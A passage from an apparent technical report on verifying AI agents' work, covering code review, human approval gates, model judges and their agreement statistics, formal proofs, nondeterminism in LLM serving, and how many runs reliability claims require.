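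Developers' accounts fit the company's figures. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large multinational software company. The survey asked how review had changed since colleagues began writing code with AI. Reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted to had become more frequent for 47% and less frequent for 19%. 40% said subtly incorrect code had become more common, and 26% said it had become less common. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved its problem but broke how nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed only after merging the code.

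Reviewers had also lost the shortcut of reading a trusted colleague's code lightly and a newcomer's closely. An author's record is of little use when reviewers cannot tell how much of a change the author wrote or even read. One developer said every change now needed as much scrutiny as an intern's.

Respondents who had used AI to review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who hadn't, probably because heavy loads drive people to try it. But most respondents thought AI had made their reviews better and faster, so the tools may help with each review without reducing the backlog.

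### Reviewing decisions before the work is finished

One way to use less human attention is to have people approve a few decisions that determine the rest. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tried this with agents that carry out social science research from a dataset to a draft paper. They compared two versions that used the same model. In the first, the agents did everything. In the second, fixed code prepared the data and ran the statistics, and a researcher had to approve the research question, then the method (before seeing the final estimates), then publication. Expert reviewers found at least one critical defect in 72 of 100 runs of the first version and 16 of 100 of the second.

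The comparison makes the second version look somewhat better than it is, because Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a defect contained, not a failure, if the researcher refused to approve a flawed paper. This is sensible if the aim is to stop bad work from being released, but it does not mean that 84 runs produced a sound paper. In 35% of the runs with human approval, the method still could not credibly support a causal claim.

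A smaller experiment tested the two safeguards separately and together, with 20 runs for each combination. Fourteen runs failed with neither safeguard, nine with human approval alone, seven with fixed code alone and four with both. When human approval was added to fixed code, failures fell from seven to four, a difference that could easily be chance. The results support taking calculation away from the model more strongly than they support any particular amount of human approval.

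One case shows how the safeguards can work together. An agent proposed estimating the effect of a Chinese health insurance scheme by comparing rural people, who were covered, with urban people, who weren't. The comparison is valid only if both groups were following similar trends beforehand, and a fixed statistical test showed that they weren't. The model's early drafts understated the problem, but the researcher read the test result and refused publication.

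### How a model judge grades a run

A model judge costs far less than an expert. The simplest kind receives the task and the agent's output, and labels the attempt a success or a failure. More careful designs use a rubric, a list of separate criteria with points for each.

Good rubrics are hard to write, as Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* when they built a judge for agents that operate websites. Models writing the rubrics added requirements that the user had never stated, and their criteria overlapped, so agents lost points several times for one early mistake. When a model wrote and applied the rubric in the same request, the criteria drifted towards whatever the agent had done. The researchers therefore had the model write the rubric from the task alone, before it saw the run.

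Their judge, the Universal Verifier, then picks out the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and gives them precedence over the agent's statements. It also checks for unrequested side effects, such as an added warranty. It gives a score for how well the agent worked and a separate yes or no for whether the user got what they wanted. An agent that does everything right but is blocked by a login wall gets a high score and a "no".

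To test a judge, researchers compare its verdicts with people's. Raw agreement can mislead. If an agent succeeds in 90 of 100 runs, a judge that passes 90 runs at random will agree with a perfect human grader 82% of the time, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The random judge scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1. A judge with 85% agreement on these runs would score only (0.85 − 0.82)/0.18, or about 0.17.

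Rosset and colleagues compared their judge with two older ones, WebVoyager and WebJudge, on 140 runs labelled by in-house experts and 106 labelled by outside annotators. Each cell below lists the in-house figure first.

| Judge | Kappa | Failed runs it accepted | Successful runs it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 0.31 / 0.13 | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebJudge | 0.44 / 0.26 | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
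| Universal Verifier | 0.64 / 0.58 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

The older judges ran on older models, but this explains only part of the gap. When WebVoyager ran on the newer model, it accepted 10% of the failed in-house runs, down from 45%, but rejected 44% of the successful ones, up from 24%.

The outside runs are the fairer test, because the team had refined its judge against the in-house runs. They also show that a judge can reject most failures and still leave many among the runs it accepts. The published figures imply that only about 18 of the 106 outside runs had succeeded. The Universal Verifier accepted about 12 of those and about 7 of the 88 failures, so more than a third of the runs it accepted had failed. With an agent that usually succeeds, that share would be much smaller. A company therefore has to know roughly how often its agent fails before it can tell how far to trust a judge's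 approval.

On the outside runs, human annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.53 to 0.57, about the same as the judge's agreement with them. Matching human verdicts is a modest standard, because people can miss failures. After reading the judge's reasoning, the annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. They had probably overlooked many of these failures, though some annotators may have deferred to the judge.

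### Errors that judges share

If an agent gets a fraction *e* of its rows wrong and the judge misses a fraction *m* of those errors, the share of rows that are wrong and undetected is *e* × *m*. With *e* at 10% and *m* at 20%, that is 2%. A company that measures *m* on errors unlike the ones this agent makes may get too low a figure. For example, if the agent rates a crash as minor because its training data contained little about such crashes, a judge built on the same model may well accept the rating for the same reason.

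Switching to another developer's model removes some of this overlap but not all. Dong and colleagues ran their video judge on a Gemini model and again on a GPT model. The two models' biases differed on most qualities, but both scored factual accuracy too high, by 0.83 and 0.66 points on the five-point scale.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) measures overlap on a larger scale, though between reviewers rather than between a reviewer and the author of the work. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to models and two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors at about four cents each, and the weakest caught 30. Together the systems caught 93. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, so the benefit came from using different reviewers.

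All 11 systems missed the same seven of the 100 errors. If they had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500. All seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something a careful reader would expect to find. In one paper, the deleted text included a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. Without that statement, a reader should at least ask whether the researchers had left out unfavourable results, but none of the systems flagged the omission.

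Omissions matter a great deal for work like the hazard table because a hazard that the agent never listed isn't on the page for a reviewer to question, as a wrong rating would be. A judge is more likely to find a missing hazard if the rubric covers it explicitly, for example by listing every driving situation that the table must include. Somebody has to write that list first.

Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 caught 71 planted errors but made 512 comments, and nobody established how many of the other comments were valid. A language model also decided which comments matched which planted errors, and a person only spot-checked its decisions, so the small differences between systems mean little. The cost of four cents per error leaves out the time someone would need to read the comments.

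Every team Pan and colleagues interviewed that used a model judge also had people review the output. In two of the systems, the judge gives each answer a confidence score, and experts receive the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The random sample is important because if the judge misses the same errors as the agent, it will give high scores to answers containing them, and experts will see those answers only through the sample.

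### Proofs that a computer checks

A formal proof makes it irrelevant whether the agent's work looks right. Someone writes the requirement as a mathematical statement about the program, and the agent writes a proof of it in a language such as Lean. A small program called a proof checker then tests every step against fixed rules of logic. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, observed that invented nonsense does no harm because the checker rejects it and the agent has to try again. In the terms of Barr and colleagues, the checker is a sound oracle for the stated requirement but not a complete one, because a correct program may still lack a proof.

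The obstacle used to be that such proofs took experts years to write. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by a team from Anthropic and the company Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, or running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. Fuzzing checks only the inputs that are tried, whereas the proofs cover every input up to a size limit. While working on the proofs, Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

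Users do not need to read Claude's 180 million lines of proof, but they do need to know what the proofs cover. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), a program that starts from one of 239 chosen entry points and receives an input under 64 megabytes will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. This holds within a mathematical model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system. The guarantee is valuable because attackers often exploit memory errors. However, an image library that turned every photograph black would also satisfy it, because the proofs do not cover whether the output is correct.

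The reliability of a formal proof also depends on the software that checks it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean that made a short, false proof appear to have been checked. Lean's developers have fixed the bug. De Moura, who created Lean, notes that users can export proofs and check them with independent programs, which guards against a fault in any one checker.

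### Whether the requirement is the right one

Proof moves the difficulty to the requirement. An AI system translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved the result correct. The theorem that de Moura gives for it is short. For any data *d* smaller than one gibibyte and any compression level *l*,

decompress(compress(*d*, *l*)) = *d*.

This is what most people want from a compression program, but two functions that only copied the file would also satisfy the theorem. The theorem also covers only files that the program itself compressed, while an attacker can send any file. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how the blogger kirancodes fuzzed the program and found two bugs. Bowne and Spindler (2026), in *Formally Verified Code*, give the number of test runs as 105 million. One bug allowed a denial-of-service attack, which makes a program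 unusable, and no requirement had ruled it out. The other was in the Lean runtime, the software that runs Lean programs, which the proof relied on working correctly. Neither bug was in the part that the proof covered, so neither contradicted the proof.

The same thing could happen in a car with the stopping-distance function that left out the driver's reaction time. If an engineer states the requirement as *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*), no proof of the faulty function will pass the checker. If the engineer also leaves out the reaction time and writes *v*²/(2*a*), the proof will pass, but the car will need 20 metres more to stop than the program calculates.

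Much of what companies ask of agents has no formal statement. The brake supplier could formalise the rule that turns three ratings into an integrity level and prove that the software applies it correctly, but it could not prove that a late build-up of brake pressure at motorway speed deserves a severity rating of S3, because that depends on what happens to people in crashes.

People have much less to review when a requirement can be stated formally. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a 13-million-line proof of a theorem that fits on one line, and mathematicians had agreed on that line long before Claude wrote the proof. Business software rarely comes with an agreed statement of what it should do. If an engineer has the agent write the formal requirement along with the code, the requirement may also be plausible but wrong, and the proof checker cannot detect that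 error.

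## Why the same agent behaves differently from run to run

A test, a reviewer or a proof checks one output. The brake supplier's safety manager can use fifty good tables as grounds for relying on next month's only if the agent behaves in use as it did in the tests. Agents often behave differently, even when nobody has changed the request, the model or the settings.

This non-determinism is different from unreliability, which means failing too often. An agent that gives the late build-up of brake pressure at motorway speed a rating of S1 on every run is repeatable but always wrong. Another agent might word the hazard differently each time but always rate it S3, and the supplier would have no reason to object. Two other problems can look like non-determinism from outside. If the rating changes because the engineer wrote "stopping" instead of "braking", the input has changed and the agent is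 sensitive to wording. If the rating changes after the vendor replaces the model, this is adaptation, which means a lasting change in behaviour after testing.

### Random choices in the output

A language model computes a score *z* for every token that could come next, and software then picks one. Usually it picks at random, with probabilities

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*),

where *T* is a setting called the temperature. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy example in which a support agent's next token determines how it handles a refund request. The scores are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for passing the case to a person, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for refusing. At a temperature of 1, the agent looks up the order 64% of the time and refuses 2% of the time. At 0.5 the share of lookups rises to 87%, and at 2 it falls to 45%.

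The more steps a run has, the more likely the agent is to take a less likely action at least once. If the brake agent faced a choice like this at each of its sixty steps and took the most likely action 87% of the time, it would do so at every step in only about 1 run in 4,500. At 99% per step, it would do so in 55% of runs.

The random numbers come from an algorithm that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. An engineer can fix the seed, or set the temperature to zero so that the software always takes the highest-scoring token. Either would make the output repeatable if the scores were identical on every run, but on most servers they vary slightly.

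### Rounding errors on shared servers

Computers store numbers like these with a limited number of significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions:

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Here 1e20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros. In the first line, 0.1 is so small next to 1e20 that rounding removes it. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first, so 0.1 remains. A model computes its scores with many additions, so adding in a different order gives slightly different scores.

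*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains that the order changes mainly because servers process customers' requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is. With few requests, the software may split a long sum among several cores of the graphics processor (GPU) running the model and then add up the partial results, so that no core sits idle. With many requests, each core can do whole sums by itself. The same request can therefore go through a different order of additions when the server is busy than when it is quiet. The server would give the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests, but no customer controls what the others send. Many people had instead blamed the unpredictable order in which GPU cores may finish, but when the company repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times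 on a GPU, it got exactly the same result every time.

The company asked a large open model 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman". It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The company then replaced the kernels, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic, with batch-invariant ones. These add up a request's numbers in the same order however many other requests the server is handling. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

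Batch invariance means that the same prompt, seed and configuration produce the same output regardless of the server's state, including which other users' requests it is handling.

Output can vary even without batching. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) found that a standard routine on one type of GPU gave varying answers to a single request running alone. In one case a token's score moved from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th step, so a different token ranked first. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) found that rounding noise shifted a token's probability noticeably when that probability was between 0.1 and 0.9, and much less when it was near 0 or 1. The pattern was similar for all four models and every type of GPU tested. Rounding is therefore most likely to change the output where the top tokens have similar probabilities. In a hazard table, that could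 well be the digit after the S in a severity rating.

A system's text can change from run to run without making the system less accurate. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a model 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. The wording changed on 790 of them and the final answer on 33, but accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. A company that checked only the accuracy score would have missed that some answers had changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

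### From one token to a different run

Every token the model produces becomes part of the input for the next, so one different token tends to change the ones that follow. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two answers to a request often matched for hundreds of tokens at the start, but after the first mismatch, most pairs had almost no further text in common.

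Run-to-run variation may only change the phrasing in a chat, but in an agent it can change what happens. Hydari and Iqbal describe a data agent that searches for customer records marked "active" in one run and "active" or "pending" in another. The two queries differ by a few tokens but return different customers. Qi and colleagues saw this kind of change in a standard test of function calls, the structured requests through which a model uses its tools. When they changed only the other requests in the batch, the model made a different call in 2 of 188 queries.

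Suppose the brake agent searches for "slow pressure build-up" on Monday and "delayed braking" on Thursday. The searches return different workshop reports, which go into the model's next input and affect what it searches for next. The final table from one run may include a hazard that is missing from the other, even though a reviewer would not call any step in either run a mistake.

The tools and the data vary too. The table applies Hydari and Iqbal's classification of the sources of variation to the brake agent.

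| Source of variation | Example | What would hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The model picks a less likely search term | A fixed seed or temperature zero |
| Server | Other customers' requests change the rounding | Batch-invariant arithmetic |
| Assembly of the input | The scaffold retrieves different background documents | A saved copy of the exact input |
| Control of the loop | A slow search times out and the scaffold carries on without it | Fixed retry rules and recorded timing |
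| Tools and data | A workshop files a new report between runs | A snapshot of the data or recorded tool results |

An engineer who repeats yesterday's request and gets a different answer cannot tell from the answer which of the causes in the table is responsible. One of those causes, a new workshop report, is strictly a new input rather than non-determinism.

### What a repeatable model costs

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't always use the fastest arrangement for each sum. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the new kernels and 42 after some improvement. The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, soon adopted the approach, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a slowdown of about 34%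 for their version, and *CoRun* (2026) measured server throughput losses of up to 74%.

Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode cut output by 56%, from 931 tokens per second to about 415, in a small and unfavourable test. Eleven requests were running, and the mode slowed all of them although only one needed a repeatable answer. In their larger tests, which processed 4,096 requests in bulk, the loss was between 24% and 36%.

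Their alternative, LLM-42, leaves the fast kernels in place and corrects the results afterwards:

1. The server generates a few dozen tokens in the usual way, in a batch with whatever other requests are present.
2. It recomputes those tokens in a single pass of fixed size, so the additions always happen in the same order.
3. If the two versions agree, it releases the tokens to the customer.
4. If they differ, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, takes the recomputed token at that point, discards the rest and continues from there.

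The server also replaces its stored intermediate results with those from the fixed pass, because small differences in them could affect later tokens. The method is practical because checking many tokens at once takes much less time than generating them one by one, and because mismatches are rare. More than half of the requests needed no correction. Checking longer stretches takes less time per token but wastes more work after a mismatch. The server regenerated about 7% of its output with stretches of 32 tokens and about 46% with stretches of 256. LLM-42 therefore checks short stretches from several requests together. In the test with eleven requests, it produced 911 tokens per second.

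LLM-42 cannot reuse stored results from one turn of a conversation to the next. This weakness matters for agents because they send back a growing history at every step.

By November 2026, the slowdown from making outputs repeatable had shrunk further. Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but outputs can still vary because the server switches between kernels as the load changes. Xin and colleagues' system, Detent, fixes the few values that determine which kernel the server uses. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another popular serving program. In their tests of live traffic, LLM-42 took 15% to 20% longer than Detent when 2% of requests needed repeatable answers, and four to five times as long when all of them did. Detent's speed depends on tuning it for the expected traffic,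 and one workload took more than four times as long with the wrong tuning. Qi and colleagues instead fixed the shape of the batch. One version of their method took less than 1% longer than ordinary batching in PyTorch, a general-purpose machine-learning library.

Cost is therefore no longer a strong objection for a company that runs an open model on its own machines. Customers of hosted models have less choice. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) notes that hosted services don't guarantee repeatable output, and quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that even at temperature zero "results will not be fully deterministic". Even on a company's own machines, Detent's guarantee covers only one combination of model, hardware, software and settings. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version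 of the GPUs can change the answers.

### Specifying what "deterministic" means

*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) gave the first formal definition of what the deterministic modes were supposed to achieve. On a fixed model and deployment, two requests with the same prompt and random number generator state must get bit-for-bit identical scores at every position that both answers reach. The definition does not mention batching, so it also covers everything else a server may do differently, such as reading a long prompt in pieces or reusing stored results from an earlier request.

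Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, each with two versions of the attention kernel. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four combinations passed every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, all four failed under every kind of variation tested, including changes to the batch. The modes still reduced the variation in most cases, and a mismatch in the scores does not always change the text. But a company cannot assume that switching on a deterministic mode eliminates the problem for every model.

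They then built a serving system, Vosti, with a machine-checked proof that it meets the definition. It matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. Vosti is slower than ordinary serving, and the proof assumes that components such as the compiler that turns the kernels into GPU code work correctly.

### Whether repeatable models would solve verification

Repeatability makes debugging, testing and auditing much easier. If the brake agent gives a hazard the wrong severity, an engineer who has saved the inputs and tool results can replay the run up to that row, change one instruction and attribute any difference to the change. Tests also stop failing at random. Xin and colleagues point out that anyone with the same deployment and settings can rerun a request and compare the output bit for bit, which would let an auditor confirm that the recorded output came from that model.

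None of this makes the output correct. The stopping-distance function that left out the driver's reaction time was an ordinary deterministic program that gave the same wrong answer every time. Qin and colleagues say that their definition does not specify correct behaviour, since a system could meet it while computing the wrong scores.

Even an agent built on a deterministic model can produce different results from run to run, because its inputs can change. If a workshop files a report overnight, a good agent should change its table the next day to take the new report into account.

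The hardest limitation is that deterministic serving does not stop small changes in the input from changing the output. When two severity ratings are nearly tied, the model chooses the same one every time the supplier sends exactly the same text, but an extra sentence in the report could still change the rating, just as rounding did before. The safety-regulated company in Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues' interviews had to document the limits of its tool's behaviour. With a deterministic model, it could record the exact output for every report it had tested, but it could not tell from that record how the model would rate new reports.

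### The argument for variation

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that deterministic inference does harm. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and deterministic inference shows only one of them. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a hundred samples, a test at temperature zero may never show it, but customers who use the model at a higher temperature will eventually see it. The paper reports that models which looked perfectly reliable on standard prompts often failed when the researchers rephrased or reordered the prompts. It also points to methods that use variation to improve answers, such as sampling several solutions to a mathematics problem and taking the most common result.

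Testing at temperature zero can also distort a score. A model that would answer a question correctly in 60% of samples gets it right every time at temperature zero, while one that would answer correctly in 40% may get it wrong every time. Didenko and colleagues cite Miller's similar warning that lowering the temperature may reduce variation only by biasing the estimate.

These are good reasons not to judge an agent by one run at temperature zero, but they are much weaker reasons against repeatable arithmetic, because runs can vary and still be repeatable. With a hundred different seeds on a deterministic server, a company sees a hundred different runs and can replay any of them exactly. Xin and colleagues did this with 512 answers sampled at a temperature of 1, and every one was identical when they repeated it in a different batch. Sampling also doesn't fix errors that the model makes every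 time, as Litvak found with the planted errors.

### Letting the work vary but fixing what it can change

*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) proposes letting the model's output vary while controlling what that output can affect. The agent starts from an approved state, such as a particular version of the code, and works in a separate area where its results have no official standing. Before the run, the company decides which properties of the result matter and what conditions they must meet. A final check applies those conditions, and only a result that passes becomes the new approved state. Two results are equivalent if the properties that matter are the same in both, however much they differ otherwise.

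Their example is an agent that has to make a payment system reject invalid IBANs (international bank account numbers). The seven conditions include passing the old and new tests, adding no unapproved library, and leaving the new tests unchanged. In one run, the agent writes the validation code directly and passes. In another, it uses an unapproved library, and the check rejects the result even though the code may work. In a third, it structures the code differently but meets the same conditions, so the company can accept the result as equivalent to the first.

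The scheme can miss differences that its list of properties does not cover. The requirement and the tests do not specify whether the system should accept an IBAN in lower-case letters, so one approved version might accept it and another reject it. The check also has to happen before the agent does anything irreversible. A company can discard a rejected code change, but it cannot take back a payment or an email that the agent has already sent.

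Mandl and colleagues have not tested the scheme. The closest evidence they cite is Dhage's study of repeated agent runs on regulated tasks. Restricting the agent to fixed states, forcing its choice of tool and validating its output had mixed effects on repeatability. When software also checked the agent's plan against a fixed format before any tool call, the remaining variation disappeared in most configurations.

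The supplier could treat two runs as equivalent if their hazard tables list the same hazards with the same ratings, even if the wording differs. If the ratings differ, someone still has to decide which table is right. Matching tables may also both be wrong. Mandl and colleagues recommend their approach mainly for work that is much easier to check than to do. Where checking is as hard as the work, they expect the final check to rely on human judgement, with the agent as an assistant.

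## How many runs a reliability claim needs

Because an agent can behave differently from one run to the next, a single success shows only that it can do the task. The number of runs a company needs depends on what it wants to claim. A few runs of a large benchmark may show that one agent is much better than another. Showing that an agent fails in fewer than one job in a thousand takes about three thousand runs with no failures, and somebody has to check every one.

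### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Testers summarise repeated runs with three figures. The first, pass@1, is the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is pass@k, and the chance that all *k* succeed is pass^k. If an agent attempts a task *m* times and succeeds *c* times, the estimates are:

pass@1 = *c*/*m*

pass@k = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

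pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, which is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. For a whole benchmark, testers average the results over the tasks.

Suppose the brake agent produces an acceptable table in 9 of 10 runs on the same project. Of the 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs, 126 leave out the failed one, so pass^5 is 126/252, or 50%. Every set of five includes a success, so pass@5 is 100%. Raising 0.9 to the fifth power would give 59% for pass^5, but this shortcut overestimates pass^5 on average when the 0.9 comes from only a few runs.

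Two agents can have the same pass@1 and still be very different to work with:

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same half of its tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Solves every task half the time | 50% | 97% | 3% |

A company can find out which tasks the first agent fails and give those to people, but it can't know in advance which jobs the second agent will get wrong. The second agent is better only if the company has an oracle, meaning a way to recognise a good result, because it can then run the agent five times and keep an attempt that worked. The brake supplier has no oracle for its severity ratings, so a high pass@5 would be of little use to it.

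### Sixty thousand runs of coding agents

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much benchmark scores vary by chance. They ran all twelve combinations of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, producing 60,000 trajectories.

The best and worst of the ten scores for each combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Many published scores come from a single run, so a reported improvement of two or three points may be luck. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread for any combination, but it lowered one model's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%. This drop supports the warning by Joshi and colleagues that tests at temperature zero can misrepresent a model.

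Two runs on the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory. In one example at temperature zero, a model had to change how the Django web framework splits lists into pages. Its reasoning was identical in two runs for 93 tokens. In one run, the model then searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

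Average scores made the agents look much more dependable than they were. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on average (pass@1), 52.9% at least once in five runs (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). The strongest combination of model and scaffold, which used Devstral-2, solved 63.5% on average, 76.2% at least once and 49.1% every time. With the other scaffold, Devstral-2 averaged only 34.9%, so the choice of scaffold mattered far more than chance variation between runs.

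All three models were open-weight and are no longer among the strongest. A current agent that solves nearly every task in the benchmark would have less room to vary. But companies now give agents longer tasks, and Bjarnason and colleagues expect variation to grow with task length because an early difference can affect more later steps.

### Telling two agents apart

The number of runs needed to compare two agents follows from a standard formula. Let σ be the standard deviation of an agent's score from run to run, and Δ the true difference between the two agents. Each agent then needs

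*n* ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ)²

runs. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that two equally good agents would appear to differ in only 5% of such comparisons. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which means that the comparison would detect a true difference of Δ in 80% of cases.

The median standard deviation in the study was 1.5 points. To detect a difference of 2 points, *n* must be at least 2 × (2.8 × 1.5/2)² = 8.8, so each agent needs nine runs. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. The table gives the runs per agent for the lowest, median and highest standard deviations that Bjarnason and colleagues observed.

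| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These numbers apply to a benchmark of 500 tasks, but the brake supplier has only fifty old projects. With a tenth of the tasks and a similar mix of easy and hard ones, the standard deviation would be about √10 times larger, or 4.7 points. The supplier would need about 90 runs of each agent to detect the same 2-point difference. That is 4,500 attempts per agent, the same total as nine runs of 500 tasks.

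Extra runs also don't reduce the error that comes from the choice of projects. They show more precisely which agent does better on those fifty projects, but the fifty may happen to suit one of the agents, and only adding more projects can reduce that error.

### Ruling out rare failures

The supplier's safety manager has a different question, which is how often the agent will produce a bad table. If each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, the manager needs enough successful runs to make this chance 5% or less:

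*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

To claim with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, a tester needs 299 runs without a failure. For a failure rate below 0.1%, the tester needs 2,995. The required number is roughly 3/*p*, where *p* is the failure rate to rule out. The 95% confidence means that an agent that fails 1% of the time or more would complete 299 runs without a failure at most 5% of the time.

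At the same confidence, the manager's fifty good projects show only that the failure rate is below about 5.8%. An agent that spoiled one table in twenty would still have roughly an 8% chance of getting all fifty right. Allowing one failure in the test plan raises the number of runs needed to support the 1% claim to 473.

The runs can be inexpensive, but checking their outputs takes a lot of an engineer's time. At the $1.68 per analysis that Miao and colleagues paid, 2,995 runs would cost about $5,000. If an engineer needs a day to check each hazard table and works 220 days a year, checking 299 tables would take over a year, and checking 2,995 would take more than 13 years.

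The calculation also assumes that the supplier's engineers notice every failure. If they caught only 44% of bad tables, like the raters in the study by Dong and colleagues, 299 apparently clean runs would support a claim that the failure rate is below about 2.3%, not 1%. They would need 680 such runs to support the 1% claim.

### When the runs are not independent or representative

Ten runs on each of thirty projects support the 1% claim only if all 300 results are independent. If the agent's success depends entirely on the project, the nine repeats on each project add no information, and the supplier has only 30 independent results, which support a claim of about 9.5%. Real agents fall between these two cases because some failures recur on every run and others only on some. With a limited budget, the supplier learns more about the agent's failure rate from a new project than from another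 run on an old one. If the supplier makes the agent fully deterministic, repeating an identical input adds no information.

The test cases must also resemble the work the agent will do. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) wrote that test results can support a prediction only if the cases are statistically representative of the inputs in use. They added that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure measured in one environment into a figure for another. Suppose 5% of the supplier's future projects concern electric cars, and the agent gets 20% of those wrong. These failures make up 1% of all its work, but if the old projects all concern petrol cars, no number of runs on them will reveal the problem.

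*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) requires three things of a reliability claim: a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence gathered under those conditions. "The agent is 99% reliable" lacks all three. A usable claim would be, for example, that the agent rates no hazard lower than a panel of engineers would, in projects on passenger-car brakes with complete failure reports, as shown by 299 such projects. The claim would also have to name the model, prompts and tools, because the evidence may no longer apply when any of them changes.

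### Why testing alone cannot establish very high reliability

The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli applied this arithmetic to safety-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system that is allowed a failure probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. A system at that limit fails on average once in about 10 billion hours. A tester running one copy would wait an average of about 1.14 million years to see a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to about 114 years.

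Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after watching a program run for *t*₀ hours without failure. The chance that it survives another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*),

so there is an even chance that it will last as long again. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion hours without failure has to watch for a billion hours first. Strong prior evidence could shorten the wait, but it is hard to get. If a development method has produced *n* good systems out of *n*, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the expected chance that the next one will be good is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, or about 92%, which is far too low to support a claim of one failure in a billion.

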